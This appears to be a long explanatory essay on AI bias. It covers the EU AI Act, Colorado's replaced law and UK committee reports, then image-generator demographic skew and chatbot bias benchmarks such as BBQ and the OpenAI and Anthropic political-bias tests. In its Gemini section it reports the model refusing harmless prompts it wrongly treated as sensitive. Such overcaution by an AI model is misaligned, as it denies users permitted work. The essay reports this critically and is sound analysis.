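If the retailer becomes the provider, the vendor still has to help. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

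That exemption could matter greatly for general-purpose AI. A company that builds a tool for ranking CVs on top of a language model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the model's developer has ruled out such uses, the developer doesn't have to give the company this help, although it may know far more about the model's biases. Schnurr also describes a human resources department whose staff rank applicants themselves but ask a general AI assistant to summarise CVs. It is unclear whether this makes the employer a provider. If it does, many ordinary users of AI will acquire duties designed for developers. If it doesn't, an assistant that writes less favourable summaries for one group could affect hiring, and no one would have a duty under these four articles to correct it.

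### No figure, and no finished standard

None of the four articles sets a maximum allowable difference between groups. Article 10 requires "appropriate" measures and "sufficiently representative" data, and refers to discrimination that other EU laws prohibit. Those laws set no general maximum either. Their test for neutral practices resembles the disparate impact test in US law.

In the invented case, an authority would probably regard a ratio of 0.70 among 4,000 applicants as a risk to equal treatment. If the ratio were 0.88, one retailer might suspend the tool and another keep it, and each could defend its decision. The Act sets no minimum sample for the vendor's test either. With only 100 minority applicants, the 95% margin of error on their 46% rate is about 10 percentage points, so the ratio of 0.92 that looked reassuring before the sale was compatible with a true ratio from about 0.72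 to 1.12.

The EU leaves this kind of detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC is responsible for the AI standards. In guidance written before the July amendments, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, listed one called "Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems" as under development and not yet numbered.

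A finished standard might not limit how much bias is allowed, because a company can manage a bias carefully without bringing it below any particular figure. Engineers are well placed to choose a sample size or a method of measurement, but how much disadvantage a group should accept is a political question, and a technical committee is not an obvious place to decide it. The companies that the standard will bind can also take part in writing it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) warns that industry involvement in setting standards could dilute the Act's constraints. The paper is about AI agents, but the concern applies equally to a standard on bias.

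The late standards were one reason for the postponement. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a copy of the EU Council's announcement, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The Commission had proposed that the start depend on when standards and guidance were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. If the bias standard is still unfinished in December 2027, companies will have to decide for themselves what is "appropriate".

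The amendments are already in force, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, and so is the permission to use sensitive data. A European employer can therefore look for ethnic bias in its hiring software today, but the Act does not yet require it to suspend the tool if it finds any.

The delay also affects which systems the Act will ever cover. Under a transitional rule in the 2024 text, most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private vendor could keep an old, biased tool outside the Act by leaving it unchanged, while redesigning it to remove the bias might bring it under the Act. A law meant to encourage repair should instead give vendors a reason to fix known bias.

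### What liability law adds

The AI Act can lead to fines, but it gives rejected applicants no compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made compensation easier to claim. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of harm the directive would cover. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

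The new Product Liability Directive became law, and it applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Damage under this directive means death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Under Recital 24, in the directive's explanatory introduction, discrimination and purely financial loss should not by themselves trigger liability. If the tool had shortlisted minority applicants at the majority's rate, 150 more of them would have been shortlisted, but none could claim their lost wages under the directive. An applicant who developed diagnosed depression might have a claim, but would have to link the illness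 to the tool.

National discrimination laws, which EU equality directives require, offer a better route. Once a rejected applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But the applicant would ordinarily sue the retailer, which did not train the model. The retailer could recover the damages from the vendor only if their contract or national law allowed it. European law would give the developer most of the duty to repair the tool, while the deployer would usually compensate the people the tool had harmed. In the United States, by contrast, the plaintiffs in the Workday case are trying to hold the vendor directly liable to applicants.

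### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 focused on the result of using a system, while Article 10 focuses on the data behind it. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems each had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact.

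If the invented case had happened in Colorado under that law, the vendor would have had to notify the state's attorney general and its other known customers within 90 days of receiving a credible report from the retailer. The retailer would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that the tool had discriminated. Neither could have answered a complaint just by pointing to the other's duty. The law did not specify how large a gap was acceptable, so the attorney general and the courts would have had to work out what reasonable care required. Applicants could not have sued under the act.

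Colorado's original AI law never took effect. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from a privacy campaign group, reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite "reservations" and that attempts to amend it failed in 2025. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that the state delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and that the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer while its replacement was pending. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement during a legal challenge, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

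On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the act. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 version will not take effect. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). As of early December 2026, neither version is in force.

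DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains that the replacement law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops impact assessments. The law still requires transparency and documentation, and it gives people rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. Applicants may learn from a notice that software helped to reject them, but not that it rejects their group more often. A vendor that knows about this gap no longer has a specific duty to close it, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

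Opponents of the 2024 act argued that it would impose heavy costs on companies with staff or customers in Colorado and lead technology firms to avoid the state, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The concern about costs is reasonable, particularly for a small employer that would have had to assess a model it did not build. Whether technology firms would have avoided the state is hard to judge because the law never took effect. Companies that wanted to hire or sell in Colorado would have had to weigh compliance against losing the whole market.

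### Britain and the power to pass on liability

Britain has no equivalent of either law. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that powerful technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee wrote that deployers often have fewer resources and are not best placed to identify risks or prevent harm, and that the duty should lie with whoever is best able to prevent that harm.

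The committee's announcement, UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains how the imbalance arises. British laws that could apply to AI do so mainly when someone puts a system to use. Regulators can't test a system before its release, or block it if they consider the risk unacceptable. The committee wants a dedicated AI bill requiring everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties that depend on their role and the gravity of the risk. High-risk systems would need advance approval, and a single independent body could punish breaches.

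Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee regards the EU's duties as a possible starting point. The UK government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no bill had appeared by the time of the report. Ministers had until mid-November 2026 to reply, and no reply appears to be public.

A second parliamentary report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November. It also recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and the first of the ten gaps it lists in British law is the lack of a definition of acceptable harms. The report covers the most advanced general-purpose models, not bias, but the gap is similar to the one for bias because a developer with a duty to prevent harm must know which harms count.

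### Who is best able to prevent the harm?

The human rights committee's principle resembles an idea from the economics of accident law. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose the invented vendor has 100 customers and can retrain its model for €300,000. If each customer instead paid recruiters €20,000 a year to read every application with a foreign certificate, the total would be €2 million a year, so the vendor should make the repair. But if the model is sound and one retailer caused the gap by choosing an extreme cut-off, the retailer should change it, because it can do so for almost nothing, whereas the vendor would have to watch the settings of 100 companies.

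Only the developer of the American health risk score could change its target for every hospital, which supports the committee's view. The British police software supports that view much less, because public bodies controlled both the version and the threshold and were not weak customers dependent on a powerful vendor.

This makes the principle useful for deciding who should pay but of little use for deciding who should act first. When the retailer finds the gap, nobody yet knows whether the model or the cut-off caused it, and the retailer and the developer can each claim that the other is better placed to fix it. The law should therefore specify who does what until the cause is known. The EU sensibly has the deployer suspend the system, because it can do so at once, and the developer investigate, because its repair can reach every customer.

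A company's ability to prevent bias also depends on what it knows, which it partly controls. A vendor that never asks customers for results by group will be less able to prevent bias, and under a simple version of the principle its duty would be smaller. A law based on ability therefore must require vendors and customers to share what they learn, as NTIA recommended. Article 25 now requires a vendor to disclose known failures to a company that takes over as provider. A similar right would help customers who leave the tool unchanged.

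The party most able to repair a system may not want to. The British police chiefs, for example, reversed their own repair. A duty then achieves little unless an outsider can enforce it. This supports the committee's proposed regulator more than it supports moving duties from deployers to developers.

Technology companies also object that different rules in each country make compliance needlessly hard. Executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence to the human rights committee in February 2026, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that tech companies would welcome more global harmonisation. A vendor that sells one model in 30 countries has a fair complaint if each country sets its own test for bias. But the EU is still trying to agree a single standard for its own members, and governments that wait for a global one will leave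 known biases in place for years. They could start with duties that need little agreement about measurement, such as requiring vendors to tell every customer about a bias that one customer has found.

Sometimes no single supplier can prevent the harm. Schnurr imagines a hospital that buys four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. The first vendor releases an update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. Because the second system was tested with the old estimates, its warnings may get worse even though its vendor has changed nothing. Gardhouse and colleagues expect AI agents to make fragmented responsibility more common, and argue that requiring providers to disclose information will not solve it. In Schnurr's example, both vendors could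 meet their duties and elderly patients could still receive worse care. Like an employer that combines hiring tools, the hospital would have to test the whole process itself and repeat the test after each update.

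## Image generators: what a neutral prompt should produce

European law would require a vendor to correct a biased hiring tool without specifying how equal the tool's results must be. A court can at least compare the qualifications of the real applicants a hiring tool assesses, but an image generator draws people who don't exist. If someone types "a chief executive" without specifying sex or race, the software must still draw a particular person, and no fact about the world makes that person the right or wrong one. Bias appears only across many pictures, and measuring its size requires a view of what the pictures should have shown.

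### A hundred chief executives

Suppose a user in the United States asks for 100 pictures of a chief executive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives the American figures for 2025.

| Standard | Women required | Black people required |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US chief executives | 33 | 6 |
| Share of everyone in work in the US | 47 | 13 |
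| Share of the world's population | About 50 | No agreed count |
| Equal shares | 50 | 33 with three racial categories, 14 with seven |
| Share in the training data | Unknown, probably under 50 | Unknown |
| The user's choice | Any number | Any number |

Anyone can check whether pictures meet the first standard, and those that do give viewers an accurate impression of who does the job today. But the figure depends on whom one counts. Women held 33% of US chief executive jobs in 2024 but only 10.4% of those at Fortune 500 companies, according to SHRM, an association for human resources staff. By this standard, a user with large companies in mind should get about 10 women in every 100 pictures. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) objects that labour statistics may contain the bias that people are trying to correct. The standard is also hard to defend for prompts that don't name a job. One early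 generator drew dark-skinned faces when asked for "a person stealing". A developer who wanted to match reality would need crime statistics, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest.

The case for using the population as the standard is that an imaginary person could be anybody. The choice between the country's population and the world's makes little difference for sex, since women are about half of both, but it matters greatly for race. About three fifths of the world's people live in Asia, so if the developer used the world population, most of the chief executives would look Asian, which would surprise users in Ohio or Lagos. With either population, half of the computer network architects would be women, who hold 8% of those jobs in the United States, and a viewer might conclude that women were no longer underrepresented in the profession.

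Giving every group an equal share treats none of them as the norm, and it is the easiest standard to test. But the size of that share depends on how many groups are listed, as the table shows for race, so a developer could halve one group's share by splitting the others into more groups.

A developer that follows its training data still chose those data, even if it can say that it added no opinion of its own. Few outsiders can check what the data contain, and comparing them with a generator's pictures is difficult even when the collection is open. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), which studied pictures of lawyers, avoided estimating the bias in the training data because people write prompts differently from the captions in the collection. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) did make the comparison for the generator Stable Diffusion. The pictures were less skewed than the data for some occupations and more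 skewed for others, including teachers, who were almost balanced in the data but not in the pictures.

One reason to leave the choice to users is that they know what the picture is for. But many won't state a preference, so the software still needs a default. Early generators also followed instructions poorly. When researchers asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", most of the pictures still showed darker skin.

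All of these standards apply to a set of pictures, and software that tries to get each picture right can fail them badly. If 67% of chief executives are men, a generator that always draws a man will match the sex of a randomly chosen chief executive 67% of the time. A generator that draws women 33% of the time will match only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Any step in the process that favours the most likely picture can therefore raise the share of men from 67% to 100%.

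### The first measurements

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) found that kind of exaggeration early on, in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*. They had Stable Diffusion draw 100 faces for each of ten occupations. To classify the faces, they used CLIP, a part of Stable Diffusion that turns images into lists of numbers. They averaged CLIP's numbers for photographs of real people who had stated their sex and race, then gave each generated face the label of the nearest average.

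By this method, 99% of the software developers were white, compared with 56% of real US software developers at the time. Every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was female. The errors also followed prestige, with most cooks coming out non-white and most chefs white, even though a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white in the US workforce. *Fair Diffusion* found that CLIP has occupational stereotypes of its own, so some labels may reflect a uniform or a hairstyle more than a face, but that is unlikely to explain the gap of 43 percentage points for software developers.

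Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tried to avoid assigning a sex or race to invented people. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, and used software to sort them into 24 clusters of similar images. They then generated pictures of 146 professions with two versions of Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and recorded which cluster each picture most resembled. The next table ranks the professions by the share of their real workers who are women and divides them into fifths. The last two columns give the share of pictures that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

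| Professions | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion came close to the workforce's actual gender balance in professions dominated by men or by women, and was furthest from it in more mixed professions. DALL·E 2 showed far too few women in all professions, even those that men and women enter in equal numbers.

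### Whether the skew has shrunk

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares two of the company's later generators, using prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person".

| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |

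Racial variety improved much more than the balance between the sexes, though the share of East Asian people fell. For more than half of the prompts, GPT-4o drew 20 people of the same sex.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, have not improved steadily. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion released between 2022 and 2024. Each generated 100 pictures of 20 occupations, ten historically male and ten historically female. On average, women make up half of US workers in these occupations. Men appeared in 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% from version 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. SDXL is among the most widely used of the four. Its users don't benefit from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium unless they switch, just as the British police didn't benefit from Cognitec's later versions.

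Scientists are a useful test because the different standards give nearly the same target. Women hold 49% of US jobs in the life, physical and social sciences and 47% of US jobs overall, and an equal split would be 50%. In the four models' images, between 1% and 18% of scientists were women. That is well below all three figures, so a developer can't excuse the result by saying that people disagree about what is fair.

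The exact levels are less certain. Gupta and Brown found that 40% of SDXL's nurses were men. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) tested SDXL and five other open models and found that every nurse was a woman. The prompts differed, and the software that Gupta and Brown used to classify faces may also have mistaken women for men. They checked 50 random pictures by eye and agreed with the software on 48, but a sample that size would contain only two or three nurses. The comparison between generations is more reliable because any such error probably affected all four.

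*Beyond the Prompt* also found that one model, FLUX.1-dev, drew mostly women for most of the hospital roles tested. Models trained on broadly similar material can evidently lean in opposite directions, which suggests developers have more control over the result than the phrase "biased data" implies.

Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, generating 20 pictures for each of five occupations. Their counts by occupation add up to 70 men in 100 pictures, though their text gives 68.5%. For the same occupations, 84.5% of the open models' pictures showed men. The lower share for GPT-image-1 is consistent with OpenAI's claim of some improvement, but 100 pictures from a single prompt wording are weak evidence.

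Video generators show similar patterns. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) found that OpenAI's Sora depicted every secretary as a woman. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) examined 17 occupations and seven awards, and found that Sora's associations with race and gender mirrored real disparities. The paper counts this as bias, but someone who favours the occupational standard might count it as success, at least if Sora matched the size of the real disparities as well as their direction.

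Even agreeing on how to measure bias might not settle complaints. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) collected people's opinions of pictures from five generators and found that the usual bias metrics only partly matched those opinions.

### Changing the data or changing the prompt

A developer can change what a model learns. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that the company caused part of the bias itself by removing violent and sexual images from the training data. A test model trained on the remaining images drew almost nothing but men for "a ceo". A model trained on the full collection also favoured men, but less strongly. The filter had cut captions containing "woman" by 14% and those containing "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in more sexualised settings and that the filter itself was biased.

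To compensate, OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight. It trained a classifier to estimate the probability that an image came from the full collection rather than the filtered one. If the probability is 0.8, images of that kind are four times as common in the full collection (0.8 ÷ 0.2), so the image counts four times in training. With these weights, the frequency of both words came within about 1% of its original level. The weights only restored the balance of the original data, in which chief executives were still mostly men, so OpenAI in effect applied the training-data standard. Amsterdam, by contrast, reweighted its welfare data to make two groups equal.

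In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique with a different aim. The technique was meant to make pictures reflect "the diversity of the world's population" whenever a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender. OpenAI didn't explain how it worked, but many observers concluded that the software added words such as "female" or "Black" to the user's prompt before passing it to the model.

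Suppose a model draws 10 women in every 100 chief executives, but always draws a woman when the prompt includes "female". If the developer's software adds that word to 26% of prompts, about 33 in every 100 will be women (26, plus a tenth of the other 74). Adding it to 44% gives about 50. The developer has to choose the percentage, so it has an output standard whether or not it publishes one.

Like changing a threshold, the method is quick and needs no retraining. Its effect on DALL·E 2 is hard to judge because OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds, which could mean a rise from 2% to 24% or from 8% to 96%. Bianchi and colleagues found that DALL·E did vary the sex and skin tone of people at work. But when asked for "a disabled woman leading a meeting", it showed her listening to someone else.

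Yet Luccioni and colleagues, who began their project in early 2023, months after OpenAI announced the repair, found DALL·E 2 the most skewed of the three systems they tested. They used OpenAI's interface for programmers and couldn't tell whether the company was altering their prompts. The repair may not have applied there, in which case businesses that built products on that interface were using the unrepaired system.

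*VEAT* found that adding requests for less biased videos to Sora prompts reduced the measured bias overall, but sometimes shifted harmful associations onto already marginalised groups.

### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) reported that within three weeks users were sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that it seemed to refuse requests for white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

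The next day Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became too cautious and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

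Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). He promised new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing. In late August 2024, Google began to restore pictures of people using a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers.

Google had tried to correct a known fault in earlier generators, and both the public and its own chief executive called the result bias. Part of the explanation is that the company tested too little. No plausible standard calls for Black Nazi soldiers, so a few dozen historical prompts would have exposed the problem. But choosing which prompts to test requires a written rule for where variety stops. Google published the outline of such a rule only after the failure, in Raghavan's post. A prompt that doesn't specify what kind of person to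 show should produce a range of people, while a prompt that names a type of person or a historical setting should produce what it describes.

Such a rule would not have settled the whole argument. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the pictures as often "downplaying or even ignoring White people", a complaint that can extend to ordinary prompts. If Gemini drew 20 white people among 100 chief executives, that would be far too few by the occupational standard, which would require 85, but might be reasonable by the makeup of the world's population. Google had never said which standard it intended, so it could not show that any of its ordinary pictures were correct.

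The episode also helps explain why companies react faster to an overcorrection than to the original bias. One picture of a Black Nazi soldier is obviously false and anyone can share it, while a skew toward white male chief executives shows only across dozens of pictures, none of which is false on its own. Google withdrew its feature within weeks, but generators that drew almost no female scientists stayed in use for years.

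In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) doubted whether changing prompts would be enough and asked whether developers could correct their training data directly. Better data would help with ordinary prompts, because a model trained on many images of female chief executives is more likely to produce one without added instructions. It would also preserve context better than a rule that adds the same words to every request. But the developer would still have to decide how many female chief executives the data should contain.

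### What developers have said since

No major developer appears to have published a numerical standard for how its generator depicts people by default. OpenAI came closest to a policy in its 2025 addendum, where it wrote that its data did not imply a single "correct" balance and that images should reflect a relevant range of possibilities rather than always showing the most common type of person. Users can change the result through their prompts and settings.

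The addendum also reports a test for the mistake Google made. For prompts such as "the founding fathers", where the historical facts allow no variety, OpenAI measured how often the people pictured had the expected characteristics. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. This works as a standard for such prompts because the right answer is known and errors can be counted. It is less useful for mixed cases, such as an American senator in 1950, when only one of the 96 senators was a woman.

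For open prompts, OpenAI said it would judge progress partly by Shannon entropy, a measure that is 0 when every picture shows the same sex and 1 when half show each. This measure favours equal shares, although OpenAI says it has no ideal balance in mind. Pictures that matched the sex ratio of the US workforce would score 0.91 for chief executives and 0.40 for network architects. The choice between equal shares and workforce shares hardly matters yet, because GPT-4o's average for individuals is 0.27, about the score for a prompt that produced one woman in every 20 pictures.

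OpenAI's stated goal has also changed, from reflecting the world's population in 2022 to a hope, by 2025, of eventually fitting pictures to each user's location. That would answer the objection that a global average suits nobody, but it leaves open whether pictures should match the people who live in a place or the people who do the job there. Where women run 5% of companies, 100 pictures of company heads would show about 50 women under the first standard and five under the second.

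A developer could publish a usable standard without resolving that disagreement. The developer could promise that the generator will follow any characteristics the user names, respect historical settings, and otherwise keep each group's share between its share of the occupation and its share of the population. For chief executives in the United States, that would allow 33 to about 50 women in every 100 pictures. Testers would need large samples, since a generator with a true rate of 33% will often draw from 24 to 42 women in 100 pictures. The range would be wide enough to accommodate people who disagree, but most of the measured generators would still fall outside it for scientists.

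Developers have instead begun to publish less detail. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports how often the generator produces sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise prohibited pictures. It gives no figures for the sex or race of the people the generator draws by default, and no target for them. If an outsider requested 100 pictures of a chief executive and 95 showed men, they could call that biased but could not show that OpenAI had missed a standard it had set for itself.

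## Chatbots: tests of bias written by their own developers

Developers publish little about whom their image generators draw by default, but some have published detailed tests of their chatbots. A chatbot writes its answers with a large language model (LLM), a system trained on vast amounts of text. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both measured political bias in their models and published the scores. Each company decided what counted as bias and used one of its own models to grade the answers.

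A chatbot can apply a social stereotype, such as assuming an older person can't use a computer, or show a political slant, such as writing better essays for one party than for the other. Testers disagree about what a good answer looks like for both kinds of bias.

### A benchmark for stereotypes

The best-known test for stereotypes is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which researchers at New York University released in 2021. It contains tens of thousands of multiple-choice questions about people who differ in a trait such as age, race, religion or disability. Each story has an ambiguous version and a clear one. A question in the same style might read:

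- **Ambiguous:** A 72-year-old and a 24-year-old started work at a bank on Monday. Who found the new software difficult?
- **Clear:** The same story and question, with an added sentence saying that the 24-year-old kept asking for help while the 72-year-old finished the training early.

The model can choose the older worker, the younger worker or "can't be determined". The correct answer is "can't be determined" for the ambiguous version and the younger worker for the clear one.

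BBQ produces two scores. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. The bias score shows whether the model's answers lean towards the stereotype. For ambiguous questions, the formula is

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person − 1)

Suppose three models each answer 100 ambiguous questions.

| | "Can't be determined" | Stereotyped answer | Opposite answer | Accuracy | Bias score |
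|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 8 | 2 | 90% | 0.06 |
| Model B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| Model C | 98 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 0.02 |

Model B gets every question wrong but has a perfect bias score, so neither accuracy nor the bias score is enough alone. Every mistake Model C makes follows the stereotype, but its bias score is low because it makes few mistakes. A model that always chose "can't be determined" would get every ambiguous question right and every clear one wrong.

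In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported BBQ results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic still included bias among the standard safety evaluations in its 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Good scores and unequal decisions

A model can do well on BBQ and still discriminate in a realistic task. The benchmark names each person's group and rewards the model for declining to judge. An employer who asks a chatbot to rate CVs wants a judgement on every one, and the CVs may only hint at an applicant's group. A fair model would rate equally good applicants the same, which BBQ doesn't test.

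In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that LLMs have acquired a gap between stated attitudes and actual decisions that psychologists have found in people. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hofmann and colleagues gave several widely used models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. The models were more likely to assign speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs, to convict them and to sentence them to death. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models described them positively.

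A small difference in ratings can have a large effect on who gets a job. Suppose a chatbot rates 1,000 equally qualified applicants from each of two groups. The ratings in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, but Group B's average is 3 points lower. If the employer sets a cutoff that lets 100 people from Group A through to an interview, about 57 from Group B will get one, an impact ratio of 0.57. The employer would probably not notice anything odd about a single rating.

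Human review may not correct this. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also describe hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues (2025), in which people worked with a biased AI system. They copied the system's racial preferences almost exactly when the bias was moderate, and resisted only when it was extreme.

Testing for familiar stereotypes may also miss new ones. According to the same review, Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that LLMs choosing between candidates can develop biases towards invented social groups, even when the candidates are equally good. A benchmark built from existing prejudices would not include those groups.

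Marin-Llobet and colleagues also say that many biases have grown with each new generation of models. That claim needs more support, because the studies they cite tested many models that developers have since replaced. Lehr also owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models, though the company didn't fund the paper. The narrower point, that a good score on direct questions is weak evidence of fair decisions, doesn't depend on whether biases have grown.

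A better test would submit the same application many times and change only the detail that suggests the applicant's group. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) warns that swapping one trait for another can still give misleading results, and cites a benchmark that confused nationality with race. A name that suggests a different ethnicity may also suggest a different age or social class, so changing the name may test several things at once.

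### Two tests of political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) appeared five weeks apart.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500 questions: 100 topics, each in five versions from strongly liberal to strongly conservative | 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair from opposing sides |
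| What the grader marks | Each answer separately | Both answers in a pair |
| Grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| What counts as bias | Any of five faults in an answer | Mainly, unequal help for the two sides |
| Scale | 0 to 1, where lower is better | 0% to 100%, where higher is better |

The five faults OpenAI tests for are dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that, and refusing to answer without a good reason. Anthropic's main measure, even-handedness, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. Anthropic separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses to answer.

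OpenAI reported bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on emotionally charged questions, especially liberal ones. OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

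That last figure is a poor measure of bias in political conversations, because most people ask chatbots about other things. If one answer in 1,000 concerned politics, a rate of 0.01% among all answers would mean that 10% of the political ones were biased.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for even-handedness on Anthropic's test (97%), followed by xAI's Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%). The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, a set of standing instructions that now includes guidance on political balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Gemini's score shows that a model can do well without such instructions, but GPT-5's score may understate how even-handed ChatGPT is in ordinary use.

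LLMs tend to rate their own writing above other models' writing of equal quality, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues note, so a company's own model may be a biased grader. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 mark a sample of the answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. This is good evidence that Claude didn't simply favour itself, but weaker evidence that the marks are right, since two models trained on similar text may have the same slant.

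The tests can disagree, as two imaginary chatbots illustrate. Suppose one user asks both chatbots, "Why do our leaders allow this invasion at the border?" and another asks them, "Why do our leaders pay for racist border guards?"

| | Answer to the first user | Answer to the second user | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 | Agrees angrily, with detailed evidence | Agrees just as angrily, with equally detailed evidence | Fails, because both answers amplify the user's slant | Passes, because both users get equal help |
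| Chatbot 2 | Covers both sides calmly in five paragraphs | Covers both sides calmly in three sentences | Passes, because neither answer has any of the five faults | Fails, because the first user gets much more help |

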